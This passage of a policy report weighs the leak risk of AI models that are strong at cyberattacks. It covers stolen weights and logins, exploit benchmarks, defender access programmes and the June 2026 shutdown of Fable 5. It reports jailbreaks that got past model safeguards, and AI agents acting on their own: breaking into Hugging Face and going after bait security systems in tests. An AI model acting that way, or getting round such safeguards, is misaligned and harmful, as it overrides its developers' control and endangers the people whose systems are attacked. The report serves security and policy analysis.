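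Under the accord, the companies are to hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports January deadlines for control standards and board reviews. Reuters gives 31 January 2027 as the date for the minimum standards.

If the company gave an auditor enough access, the auditor could count the people who can open the findings store, check that old exploits have been deleted, and time how long staff take to cancel a partner's access. It could also test whether a theft would show up in the logs, which would make a later statement that there is "no evidence" of theft easier to judge. An audit that covers only how models behave would miss most of this, and an auditor hired by December may not have checked anything by then.

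The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which six countries and ten companies signed on 9 November, comes closer to dealing with breaches directly. Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft signed it, but Google, Meta, the United States and China did not. According to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026), the signatories promise to share alerts about serious incidents but set no deadline.

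Fast alerts would be most valuable when attackers get in through a tool that many companies use, as TeamPCP did with Trivy and LiteLLM. A company that learns of the compromise within hours can remove the tool and replace its keys before the attackers use them. If the alert arrives two weeks later, it mostly helps the company work out what it has lost.

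## How much does a leak matter when other models are catching up?

A leaked model does extra harm only until attackers can get an equally good one elsewhere. In April 2026, very few people outside Anthropic could use a model as good at writing exploits as Mythos Preview. By early September, anyone could download GLM 5.3, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu (also called Z.ai) that Anthropic's researchers put in the same class. A thief who stole Mythos Preview in April would therefore have had months of use before other criminals caught up, but by September the theft would have added little to what anyone could download for free.

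GLM 5.3 is an open-weight model, meaning its developer publishes the weights and anyone with enough computing power can run it. A restricted model's lead is the time until an openly available model matches its skill.

Suppose the developer's lead is L months, the theft happens t months after the developer finishes the model, and the thief needs s months to get the copy running. The thief's advantage then lasts L − t − s months, or zero if that is negative. Multiplying this by the extra damage attackers do each month gives a rough measure of the harm. If the lead is six months, the theft happens after one month, and setup takes another month, the advantage lasts four months. Halving the lead to three months cuts the advantage to one month and the estimated harm by three-quarters.

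This calculation treats every month as equally dangerous, but the first months are probably the worst because defenders have fixed the fewest flaws by then. It also assumes that the thief keeps the model private. If the thief publishes the weights, other attackers no longer have to wait for a comparable model, and the monthly damage is the total caused by every attacker who downloads them.

### How long the lead has been

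When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, Alex Stamos told Platformer that open-weight models would catch up at finding bugs in "something like six months". After that, he expected every ransomware gang to be able to find and exploit flaws without leaving traces for the police. *Anthropic is limiting access to its latest AI model, Mythos* (Nolan, 2026) quotes the head of another security company as saying that Anthropic's own people expected six to 18 months.

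The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) later measured the gap between slightly older models in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which compares GLM 5.2, an open model released in June 2026, with earlier closed models. On 70 short hacking tasks, GLM 5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 from February. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network, it got about as far as Opus 4.5 from November 2025. With a second open model included, open models were four to seven months behind, down from six to ten months in 2025. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, also found GLM 5.2 similar to Opus 4.6 and well below the strongest closed American models.

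AISI warned that these results did not predict whether open models would match the unusually large jump that Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had made in April. GLM 5.3 seems to have matched much of it within five months. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) says that models like Mythos Preview "have now arrived" outside the restricted programmes. In the paper's tests, simple techniques got past GLM 5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time, so for an attacker it is close to a model with no safeguards. The researchers work for Anthropic, which competes with GLM's developer, Zhipu, and has an interest in describing open models as dangerous.

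Other tests place GLM 5.3 further back. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* bases its estimate on an index of hacking ability from the research group Epoch AI. That lag would put GLM 5.3, released in August, level with the leading models of January or February, before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. In tests by the security company Irregular, GLM 5.3 completed only three of 13 long attack scenarios, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). That was Irregular's best result for an open model, but still behind the leading closed ones.

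These results may all be right. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), Zhipu trained GLM 5.3 specifically to find flaws by letting it practise in controlled environments. The model may therefore be better at working on a single program than at the rest of an intrusion, such as moving from one machine to another. Mythos Preview's lead was probably about five months for building exploits, but it may have lasted longer for complete attacks on a network.

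Other models may also be catching up partly because of leaks. Anthropic says that Zhipu collected a leading American model's solutions to hacking exercises before it released GLM 5.3. If those solutions helped, open models would have taken longer to catch up without them, which would mean that theft can shorten the lead.

### The AISLE test of small models

Some researchers think Mythos Preview never had much of a lead in finding flaws. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Fort describes a test by AISLE, a company he founded that has its own system for finding and repairing flaws. He gave eight small or cheap models the function that contains the 17-year-old FreeBSD flaw, explained what the function does, and asked them to look for security problems. Each model had one attempt and no tools. All eight found the flaw, including one that costs 11 cents per million tokens.

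The 27-year-old OpenBSD flaw was much harder. One open model, GPT-OSS-120b, identified the whole flaw and proposed nearly the same fix as OpenBSD's developers. Another, Qwen3 32B, had done well on FreeBSD but wrongly classified the OpenBSD code as robust.

After Fort published these results, a reader gave one of the models the repaired FreeBSD function, and it still reported a vulnerability. Fort then tested more of the models on both versions. Of the six that he tested three times on the repaired code, only GPT-OSS-120b recognised every time that it was safe, and three never recognised it. This weakens the original result a lot, because a model that flags both versions hasn't shown that it can tell them apart. If a model wrongly flagged one in ten functions in a program with 50,000 of them, someone would have about 5,000 false alarms to check.

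Fort also asked the models how they would exploit the FreeBSD flaw. Mythos Preview had got around a limit on the size of its attack by delivering it in 15 parts. None of the small models suggested this, although several gave other approaches, which Fort did not test. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated* compares this part of the test to asking how a lockpick might work, without making one and trying it on a lock.

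Fort acknowledges that his test gave the models the relevant code, sometimes with hints, and did not show that they could find and exploit a flaw unaided. Spencer Whitman of the security company Gray Swan told Nolan that the hard part is finding weak points among millions of lines of code and verifying that they lead to a real exploit. Charlie Eriksen of Aikido Security thought smaller models might get comparable results, but only with more skill and better tools around them.

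AISLE's record is better evidence for Fort's view than the test is. By April, its system had found more than 180 flaws that others had confirmed, in over 30 projects, including all 12 fixed in a single release of OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library. The system used several companies' models and didn't depend on Mythos. AISLE also cites a ranking from the University of California, Berkeley, that puts it first in three of eight categories of flaws found by AI. The ranking covers only public findings, and Anthropic has thousands it can't yet publish. Still, a skilled team evidently didn't need a restricted model to find serious flaws, so a leaked one would help such a team less than an amateur.

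### Exploits for six Firefox releases

By October, an open model could do the kind of work that Xiao and colleagues had tested with Mythos Preview in Firefox's patch gap. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) reports Epoch AI's experiments with GLM 5.3. For each Firefox release, the researchers gave the model the browser, a few simple tools and the information public on release day.

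That information included fixes for the next version, which Mozilla describes in the public source code as ordinary improvements (Cornelißen, 2026, *Offenes Modell macht Patches zu Exploits*). The model was told to look for fixes that had not reached users, then worked without help for up to 48 hours. It had to recognise which changes repaired security flaws and then build a web page that would copy a file from a visitor's computer.

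GLM 5.3 succeeded against all six releases that were current between 17 September and 26 October. Each success cost about $1,000 in computing, and the fastest took 12 hours. A criminal could use the same kind of page to steal saved passwords or the cookies that keep people logged in. The researchers described the task to the model as a security exercise, and no company's safeguards stopped them.

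The $1,000 figure doesn't include preparation. The researchers spent over $100,000 on API use for the Firefox work, including early tests and building a realistic offline environment. A criminal group would also have to pay for some of this, but only once.

The attacks on the most recent releases also needed a second, unpublished flaw to get past Firefox's protections. The model chose its own flaws, so it seems to have found this one itself, which would be more impressive than finding one by reading fixes. Mozilla fixed the flaw in Firefox 159 on 27 October, so the attack should be harder to repeat on newer versions.

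GLM 5.3 went further in one respect than Mythos Preview did in the earlier test, attacking the full browser rather than only the JavaScript engine. The tests can't be used to rank the models because they set different goals and time limits. But the results suggest that stealing Mythos Preview today would add little to an attacker's ability to turn Firefox's published fixes into exploits.

Similar attempts on Chrome with GLM 5.3 failed after the researchers had spent about another $100,000. They don't consider this strong evidence that Chrome is safe from open models, since better instructions or a stronger model might succeed.

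### XBOW's Chrome chain

An attacker also doesn't need an open model if a public one is capable enough. In August, the security company XBOW built an attack on Chrome with GPT-5.6 Sol, which anyone could use through OpenAI. The attack combined three previously unknown flaws and ran code on a Windows computer as soon as the user loaded a web page. The Hacker News' *Researchers Used a Public OpenAI Model* (2026) reports that building it took six days and about $40,000 in AI charges. Google confirmed the flaws, fixed them and paid XBOW $250,000, its top reward.

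Brendan Dolan-Gavitt, who built the chain with the AI agents, estimates that a team of four would once have needed six to nine months, or 24 to 36 person-months.

The six days came after months of practice, and XBOW's first full attack on Chrome had taken two months. The agents searched the source code, tested ideas and wrote first drafts of the exploits. People chose the targets, challenged the results and decided which flaws to combine. Google already knew about one of the flaws, so the team replaced it with a spare.

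The XBOW case is strong evidence that top experts could attack Chrome without a restricted model. It is much weaker evidence that the average criminal could, because he lacks the experts' judgement. A stolen copy of a stronger model would be most useful to people who need the model to make those judgements for them.

### How large the gap was on exploit tests

In the spring, the gap between models in building exploits was very large. *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) gave models 898 real flaws in ordinary programs, Chrome's V8 engine and the Linux kernel. For each flaw, the model received an input that triggered it and had two hours to turn that input into an attack that ran its own code. The researchers left standard defences off for these results and tested the models with their safeguards disabled.

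| Model | Who could use it | Flaws exploited, out of 898 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | Selected organisations | 157 |
| GPT-5.5 | The public | 120 |
| GPT-5.4 | The public | 54 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | The public | 15 |
| GLM 5.1 | Anyone, with the weights | 4 |

Mythos Preview exploited about ten times as many flaws as Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released only two months before announcing Mythos Preview. The gap was even larger in Anthropic's Firefox test, where Mythos Preview produced 181 working exploits and Opus 4.6 produced two. The best restricted model was about 40 times as successful as the open one. But its lead over GPT-5.5 was modest, and GPT-5.5 did better on the Linux kernel, with 22 successes to 12. Ordinary customers would have had to get past GPT-5.5's safeguards to use this ability.

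*ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) is a harder test because it keeps V8's defences switched on. It gave models 41 known V8 flaws, along with the fixes, and up to 300 rounds of work on each. Mythos Preview exploited 18 of the flaws to run its own code. Of eight public models, only GPT-5.5 did this, on one flaw and only when it used OpenAI's own programming tool. The others could usually reach the faulty code and often crash the program, but could not take control of it.

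These results suggest that a thief who took Mythos Preview in May would have gained an ability that no open model came near. By September, most of this gap had closed. *GLM-5.3* (Blanco, 2026) reports that GLM 5.3 built exploits in 50 of 410 attempts, and Mythos Preview in 56. ExploitBench contains 41 flaws, so the 410 attempts were probably ten at each flaw.

But the leading closed models had also improved. GPT-6 Astra had a perfect score on the same test by September, so a thief that month would have had little reason to steal a model from April.

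### Published fixes and unknown flaws

ExploitBench and the patch-gap experiments both give the model a fix, which shows where the mistake is. ExploitGym gives it at least an input that triggers the flaw. To find an unknown flaw, a model has to search the whole program without knowing whether it contains one. Open models could catch up at exploiting known flaws and still be well behind at finding unknown ones.

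Exploits built from published fixes also stop being useful sooner, especially now that Firefox and Chrome release updates every week. As Ament and colleagues recommend, software makers can shrink the patch gap further by keeping fixes private until they are ready to ship, but they have no equivalent way to hide a flaw already in the program.

The lead in finding unknown flaws is therefore harder to estimate. AISLE's record and the XBOW chain suggest that it is short for experts, but there is less evidence about what an open model can find by itself. GLM 5.3's extra Firefox flaw is one good example, but Epoch didn't measure how often the model could find such flaws in a large program. A leaked model may keep its advantage at finding flaws by itself for longer than the exploit tests imply.

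### Which stolen assets lose their value

The lead-time argument is strongest for the weights of a single model, because they stop giving a thief an advantage once a free model is equally good. If the lead is five months and the thief spends one month copying the weights and preparing the chips and software to run them, four months of advantage remain.

Stolen access also matters less once open models catch up, partly because a stolen login leaves records with the developer, whereas an open model on the attacker's own machines does not. Saxe argues in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* that criminals could use such private models to run teams of hacking agents. Once an open model is good enough for the job, a careful criminal would probably prefer it to someone else's account, even though the account's owner pays the bill. The open model may also cost little to run. In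 AISI's tests, GLM 5.2 cost about $6 for each task that both models could always solve, compared with about $15 for Opus 4.6.

A store of findings is different because the search is already done. It loses value as users install fixes. Better rival models speed this up only slightly, by helping other people find and report some of the same flaws.

Better open models make stolen weights less valuable, but they may make a stolen store of written flaw records more dangerous, because a thief can give the reports to GLM 5.3 instead of hiring experts. Each Firefox attack cost $1,000, so trying 100 of the best records at that price would cost about $100,000. Many programs in the store have weaker defences than Firefox. The estimate is only a rough guide, because the cost will differ between programs and some attempts will fail.

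Leaked credentials and internal knowledge don't become less useful as other models catch up. A password for the machines that hold the weights is just as useful to an intruder whether the best open model is one month behind or ten. It may become more valuable over time, because the developer keeps putting newer models on those machines.

A developer's newest internal model may always be ahead of the open ones. If open models stay six months behind, a thief who steals the newest model gets about six months of advantage whenever the theft happens. Stealing Mythos Preview now would give a thief almost nothing, but the unreleased model behind Anthropic's October exploit chains could break out of Chrome in the same month that GLM 5.3 failed to. An intruder who stays inside the developer's systems could keep the advantage by taking each new model as it appears. Progress in open models therefore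 reduces the harm from old thefts much more than the harm from future ones.

The difference in skill between models can also grow even if the lead in months stays the same. Mythos Preview came out only two months after Opus 4.6, but it exploited ten times as many flaws in ExploitGym. If one developer makes another jump like that, a six-month lead could be far more dangerous than the one in April.

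### What attackers already do with AI

In November 2026, Google's threat intelligence group reported that government-backed hackers and criminal groups were increasingly using generative AI across their operations. Arghire (2026) adds in *AI Framework Autonomously Weaponized Flaws in Real Attacks, Google Says* that some attackers run frameworks of several AI agents to get through the stages of an intrusion faster. Attackers who already have such a framework could put a stolen model into it, so they would need less than the month of setup in the earlier example.

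But there is little public evidence that open models have caused serious damage. According to Blanco, Nathan Lambert, who writes the AI newsletter Interconnects, found on 6 October that nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to GLM 5.3, more than a month after its weights came out. Lambert thinks this weakens the case for banning open models.

A month is a short time, and investigators can rarely tell which model an attacker ran in private. A victim may see the exploit but not how the attacker wrote it. The lack of known attacks is therefore better evidence against an immediate wave of disasters than against quieter use by a few capable groups.

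Saxe writes that no single task holds most of the criminal economy back. A ransomware gang has to get into a network, find something worth encrypting, negotiate, and launder the payment, and many gangs get in with stolen passwords or old, unpatched flaws. A leaked exploit-writing model would therefore help them less than you would expect from its test scores. It would help an intelligence agency more, because an agency often wants to get into one well-defended target where passwords and old flaws don't work.

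## How does the risk of leakage compare between private, restricted and general deployment?

How a developer deploys a model affects what is worth stealing, and from whom. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 are the same model, but Anthropic sells Fable 5 to the public with its cyber safeguards on and gives approved organisations Mythos 5 with those safeguards lifted. A stolen Mythos 5 login would be worth a lot to a hacker, while one for Fable 5 would be nearly worthless because anyone can buy access.

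### Who gets access, and on what terms

Outsiders know least about private deployment. Anthropic has not said how many of its staff can use the research model that produced its October exploit chains. OpenAI has described more of its internal rules for Astra. It monitors the model's work and requires a model to pass an alignment test before staff may use it.

Three developers run programmes that give outside defenders restricted models or reduced safeguards. The terms in the table come from Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, OpenAI's guide to its Daybreak programme, and Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program*.

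| Programme and tier | Who can join | What it unlocks | Main account rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Defense Access | Organisations and individuals | Malware analysis, incident response, checking flaws | API keys expire within seven days, and end on 15 December |
| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Organisations, up to 75 users | Writing exploits, authorised attacks | Background checks, company-controlled devices |
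| Anthropic, Specialized Access | Organisations, up to 25 users | Attack tests on systems such as power grids | As above, plus malware protection on every device |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Organisations and individuals | Fewer refusals on some models | Hardware security keys for individuals |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Organisations | Fewer refusals on Astra, plus special cyber models | Extra approval for GPT-6 Cyber |
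| Google, Fairwind | Governments and selected organisations | Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber | Security teams only, with a login that resists phishing |

An individual who applies to Anthropic for access needs a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Anthropic aims to decide on Defense Access within two days and on Red Team Access within two weeks. It reviews applicants for Specialized Access with the US government.

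Google had more than 650 partners when it launched Fairwind in September. It is starting with governments, operators of essential services, and technology platforms that many other organisations depend on (Flynn, *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises*, 2026). Google says it trained the model to fix flaws more than to exploit them (The Hacker News, *Google, Anthropic, and OpenAI Unveil Cyber AI Models, Safeguards, and Access Programs*, 2026). A stolen Fairwind login may therefore be less useful for building exploits than a stolen Mythos login. It would still help a thief look for flaws, because Google also says the model finds them better than Mythos 5 does.

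The developers differ in what records they keep. Anthropic keeps 30 days of customer traffic and logs each time a person reads it. Some organisations are exempt from this retention, so Anthropic holds no transcripts of their work. OpenAI treats a request to keep no data as separate from a request to join Daybreak. Google makes each partner track its own employees' use, so if a thief broke into a partner, that partner would hold some of the evidence.

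Models on general release have more safeguards. Fable 5's classifiers passed requests to the weaker Opus 4.8 in fewer than 5% of sessions in early use. When users ask Fable 5.1 to write exploits or break into systems, Anthropic still sends those requests to its Opus models. OpenAI monitors Astra whenever a customer lets the model use tools, and makes it refuse more requests from accounts that look risky.

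### How much a stolen login unlocks

Some restricted logins would be much more useful to an attacker than others. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports a test of how often models answer advanced requests, such as building a chain of exploits. GPT-5.6 Sol answered 1.5% of them with its public safeguards and 2.0% with Daybreak Blue. GPT-5.6-Cyber, which requires Daybreak Red, answered 95.0%.

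On these figures, a stolen Blue login is hardly more useful to a thief than an ordinary account. But in the ExploitBench results from the same announcement, GPT-5.6 Sol with Blue access scored highest under the standard limit on the length of each attempt, ahead of GPT-5.6-Cyber. The model evidently built exploits in that setting, so a thief who presents an attack as a routine exercise might get more from a Blue login than one would expect from the 2.0% figure.

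OpenAI has since become stricter. In September it planned to let Blue users do advanced security work with Astra after an initial group of testers. Under the current terms, Blue users still get Astra with its public safeguards unless their organisation also has Red approval. The newer GPT-6.2 Astra always requires Red approval.

### The three deployments compared

The last column of the table gives the kind of evidence behind each row.

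| | Private | Restricted | General | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People with access | Some of the developer's staff | Probably thousands, at hundreds of organisations | Up to hundreds of millions | Programme figures, partly estimates |
| Weights | On the developer's own or rented machines | Probably also at cloud companies | As restricted, on more machines | Mostly reasoning |
| Findings | Mostly in one store | Also with partners | Also with customers who scan their code | Published counts and reasoning |
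| Safeguards | Often off | Partly or wholly off | On | Published terms |
| Likeliest leak | Intruder or insider at the developer | Login of a partner or contractor | A way past the safeguards | Incidents, but few for private models |
| Detection | Good records, but tests resemble attacks | Fewer users, but exploit requests look normal | Many automatic checks, but a crowd to hide in | Incidents |
| Reversal | Impossible for stolen weights | Developer cancels the login, thief keeps the results | New classifier blocks the bypass, attacker keeps the results | Incidents and reasoning |

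### Private deployment

A private model has no customer logins to steal, so an outsider has to break into the developer. Cathedral and Hacktron both did that in the autumn, but neither reported reaching an unreleased model. Private models are therefore plausibly harder to reach, but the main reason to think so is that there are fewer ways in.

An intruder who got far enough would find more in one place. Staff often run the model without safeguards, because they need to know what it can do, and they store what it finds. After training GPT-5.6-Cyber, OpenAI used it to look for flaws in selected software. By 10 August, the model had found over 400 flaws in one operating system's kernel that could give a user extra privileges, as well as three critical flaws in a popular database and at least five in a mobile operating system. OpenAI was still working with partners to report and fix them, and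 did not name the products.

A private model can also cause a leak without a thief. OpenAI distinguishes between people misusing a model and a model taking unauthorised actions by itself, and notes that the second danger also exists inside the company. Its agents had already shown this in July by breaking into Hugging Face. OpenAI later recreated the hardest tasks from that test, with the surrounding security systems as bait. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, went after the bait in 56% of runs, while Astra never did. Limiting how many people have access would not reduce this danger, but better training and isolation evidently can.

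Private deployment has another disadvantage, this time for everyone outside the company. A developer can report individual flaws while keeping the model to itself, but it can't scan a bank's internal software or a hospital's network without their help. If rivals match the model within half a year, those organisations will first encounter this capability when attackers use it against them. This argument also rests mostly on reasoning rather than evidence, since no developer has kept a leading model private long enough to test it.

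### Restricted deployment

Every new partner adds people whose accounts a thief could steal, so the chance that at least one partner suffers a breach rises quickly with the number of partners. If 200 organisations each filled the 75 places in Anthropic's Red Team tier, 15,000 people would have access to a model that writes exploits. Defense Access has no default limit on the number of people, though it unlocks less.

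Even careful vetting doesn't prevent account theft, because the thief uses the account of somebody who has already passed. Vetting mainly stops false applicants, such as a front company for a foreign agency. Anthropic, for example, asks small testing firms for a business registration at least a year old and two testers with recognised qualifications, among other evidence. An agency that plans ahead could meet those conditions, but a criminal in a hurry probably couldn't.

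Login rules do more against theft. Defense Access currently allows API keys that last up to seven days. Someone who steals a seven-day key at a random moment has about a 93% chance of being able to use it for more than 12 hours. Mythos Preview needed only about 12 hours to build its eight Firefox exploits. Weekly replacement would have shortened the Discord group's two weeks of use, but it wouldn't stop a thief who knows what to ask for. Abolishing these keys in December should help much more.

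The risk of a leak has to be weighed against the flaws that partners fix. Suppose attackers would eventually have found one in a hundred of the 271 Firefox flaws that Mozilla fixed with Mythos Preview, and that giving Mozilla access carried a 1% chance of a leak. Mozilla's access would then have kept about 2.7 flaws from attackers, and a leak would have to give them about 270 flaws for the expected loss to equal that gain. Under the same assumptions, a leak of 20 flaws would be enough for a partner that fixed only 20, and Anthropic's search of OpenBSD alone found more than that.

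Both percentages are invented, and the calculation treats all flaws as equally dangerous. It still shows why restricted access can reduce overall risk when the partner repairs widely used software, but increase it when the partner mostly wants to try out the model.

### General release

A thief gains little by stealing access to a public model, except perhaps to avoid paying or to get around a ban on users in China. A software maker's account can still be valuable, because its saved conversations may describe unfixed flaws in the maker's products.

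General release does little to reduce the danger of weight theft, because anyone who copied Fable 5's weights would in effect have Mythos 5. The number of companies hosting the model may not change much either. OpenAI already offers both Daybreak tiers through Amazon (OpenAI, *Daybreak models are now available on AWS*, 2026), and partners can use Mythos through the same large cloud companies that offer Fable.

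The main risk is that a user finds a way past the safeguards. In OpenAI's tests, Astra refused 91.5% of requests designed to get around its training, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If each attempt were independent, ten attempts would have a 59% chance of getting at least one answer from Astra. Separate classifiers might block that answer, and an exploit takes many steps, so an attacker needs a bypass that keeps working throughout a long task.

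The worst kind of jailbreak is a universal one, which unlocks a wide range of harmful behaviour. Outside researchers spent over 1,000 hours looking for one in Fable 5 before its release and found none, although the UK AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a short test. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that somebody will probably find one eventually. If that happens, a general release could give thousands of people the abilities that a restricted programme had reserved for its partners, without any break-in.

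Anthropic or OpenAI could block the technique for everyone at once, but they would have to notice it first. The Alibaba campaign shows how much can pass through a public service before the developer stops it. The developer would still control the model throughout, which it wouldn't if someone had stolen the weights.

### The June 2026 shutdown

The first major test of a general release came within days of Anthropic launching Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. On Thursday evening Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, told administration officials that its researchers had found a way past some of Fable's safeguards. At least five other companies also contacted officials, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*.

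Officials spent hours on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. The export-control order arrived at 5:21 p.m. and barred all foreign nationals from both models. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it turned both models off for everyone. Users had lost access by about 10 p.m.

On 26 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that Anthropic could provide Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners", while Fable 5 stayed blocked (Wingrove and Metz, 2026, *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*). The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that it says blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases. The classifier also interrupts harmless programming work more often.

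The White House and Anthropic disagree about what happened on the Friday. White House adviser David Sacks said the administration had asked Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused (Nolan, 2026, *A warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down Anthropic’s Mythos model*). A person familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that Anthropic had shown a "lack of seriousness". Anthropic said it had received only spoken evidence of a narrow bypass, and that recalling models on such grounds would halt nearly all of the industry's new releases.

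Anthropic has the better evidence on how dangerous this bypass was. Amazon's researchers got Fable 5 to identify some flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. When Anthropic repeated the work with other models, Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the open model Kimi K2.7 found the same flaws. Every model it tried could write the same demonstration, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic ran these tests itself, but Katie Moussouris, chief executive of Luta Security, read Amazon's report and also thought the government's response was far out of proportion.

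The government had a better argument about timing. Amazon had reported a bypass only two days after the launch, and officials could not know that afternoon whether a worse one would follow. Anthropic also mentioned only minor, previously known flaws in its first statement and did not disclose the exploit code until 30 June. But Anthropic had told officials several times that the release was coming, and they had not objected, according to a source close to the company.

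The order suited the problem poorly because it applied the same remedy to different kinds of leak. Amazon had found a weakness in Fable's safeguards. Mythos 5 had no cyber safeguards for its partners to bypass, so the discovery was no new reason to withdraw it from them. Any partners who kept Mythos Preview still had a model that Anthropic considers only slightly weaker in most cases.

Nationality was also a poor way to decide who could use the models. An American criminal could use the same bypass as a foreign one, and a thief who steals an American partner's login looks like an American customer. The rule might have made sense as protection against foreign agents on Anthropic's staff stealing the weights, but nobody had reported that problem. The rule would also have kept some of the company's researchers from their work on making the model safer.

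The shutdown did not protect against a third kind of leak, the theft of findings. Partners' files still listed every flaw they had already found, and those who had moved to Mythos 5 lost their best tool for fixing those flaws. Lutnick's letter suggests that officials came to recognise some of these differences, since it restored access to the less protected model for a few known organisations before the more protected one returned to the public.

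A common scale might help officials respond in proportion, and Anthropic is drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The scale would score a bypass by how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone can turn it into a real attack, and how easily others can find it. On Anthropic's evidence, the June bypass would score very low on added ability. The scale covers only bypasses, but it would be just as useful for stolen access. A stolen Mythos login would score high on the first three criteria and low on the fourth, because other attackers would need a login too.

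### The case for narrow access

In May, Anthropic argued that no company yet had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse of a model like Mythos Preview. Giving it first to the makers of the most important software would let them fix flaws before attackers had anything similar. Flynn makes the same case for Google, which wants to give defenders time to adapt. The argument is strongest just after a large jump in ability, when few attackers have an equivalent model.

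Anthropic decided that its new safeguards were strong enough and released Fable 5 only 18 days after that statement. This doesn't refute the argument, but it shows how quickly a developer can change its judgement about safeguards when it also wants to sell the model.

A more serious objection is that a head start helps only those who get it and use it. Open-source maintainers still had not patched most of the flaws Anthropic had reported to them by November. Most hospitals and small companies were never in the programme and depend on other people's patches. Anthropic acknowledged in the same May statement that as many organisations as possible urgently needed to improve their defences.

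### The case for wide access

OpenAI argued in August that attackers will soon use AI at great speed, and that trusted defenders everywhere should have the best models before then. In June, when the administration asked it to limit GPT-5.6 to approved partners, the company had objected that government control of access should not become the long-term default, because it keeps the best tools from users (Axios, *Scoop*, 2026). Dozens of researchers and technology workers similarly complained in an open letter that the order against Anthropic had taken the best models from defenders without any real risk to justify it (Sy and Hudgins, for PBS NewsHour).

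Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many defenders see models refuse legitimate work at high rates. An attacker running an open model doesn't face these refusals. Strict safeguards on the best models can therefore slow defenders more than they slow a determined attacker, especially once open models are nearly as good.

The weakness in this case is that a developer can identify a trusted defender but can't keep a thief out of the defender's account. OpenAI acknowledges that models with reduced safeguards carry extra risk from misuse and from the models' own actions. It later left Astra's safeguards on for most Blue users, which suggests it found wide access easier to justify for GPT-5.6 Sol than for a model it rates as Critical.

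Security products built on Mythos 5 can give customers some of the model's benefits without giving them unrestricted logins. A security firm in Anthropic's programme can apply to offer such a product, or to have its own staff use the model on customers' behalf. Anthropic doesn't yet accept products that let customers instruct the model directly.

### The case for keeping models internal

OpenAI made the clearest practical case for keeping a model private, though only temporarily, when it held Astra back in August. It said it had written its framework so it would know what to do when a model reached this level. A developer that doesn't yet know what its model can do, or whether its safeguards work, has good reason not to let anyone else use it.

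An unnamed administration official gave Axios another reason. The official said that any model at or above the level of Mythos should go through the administration first, so that the government can make sure its own national security systems are ready. Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, accepts that the government must be able to block a release in extraordinary cases. But he told Defense One (*Anthropic suspends top AI models after US export-control order*) that the government needs a clear process that applies to every company, and that the June decision did not meet that standard.

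Delaying release is easier to justify than keeping a model internal permanently. A few weeks can be enough to test safeguards, encrypt the weights and warn the makers of the most exposed software. After that, the developer's store of findings keeps growing while outsiders can't use the model to check their own systems. OpenAI's July incidents also happened during private testing, so a developer can't assume that an unreleased model is contained.
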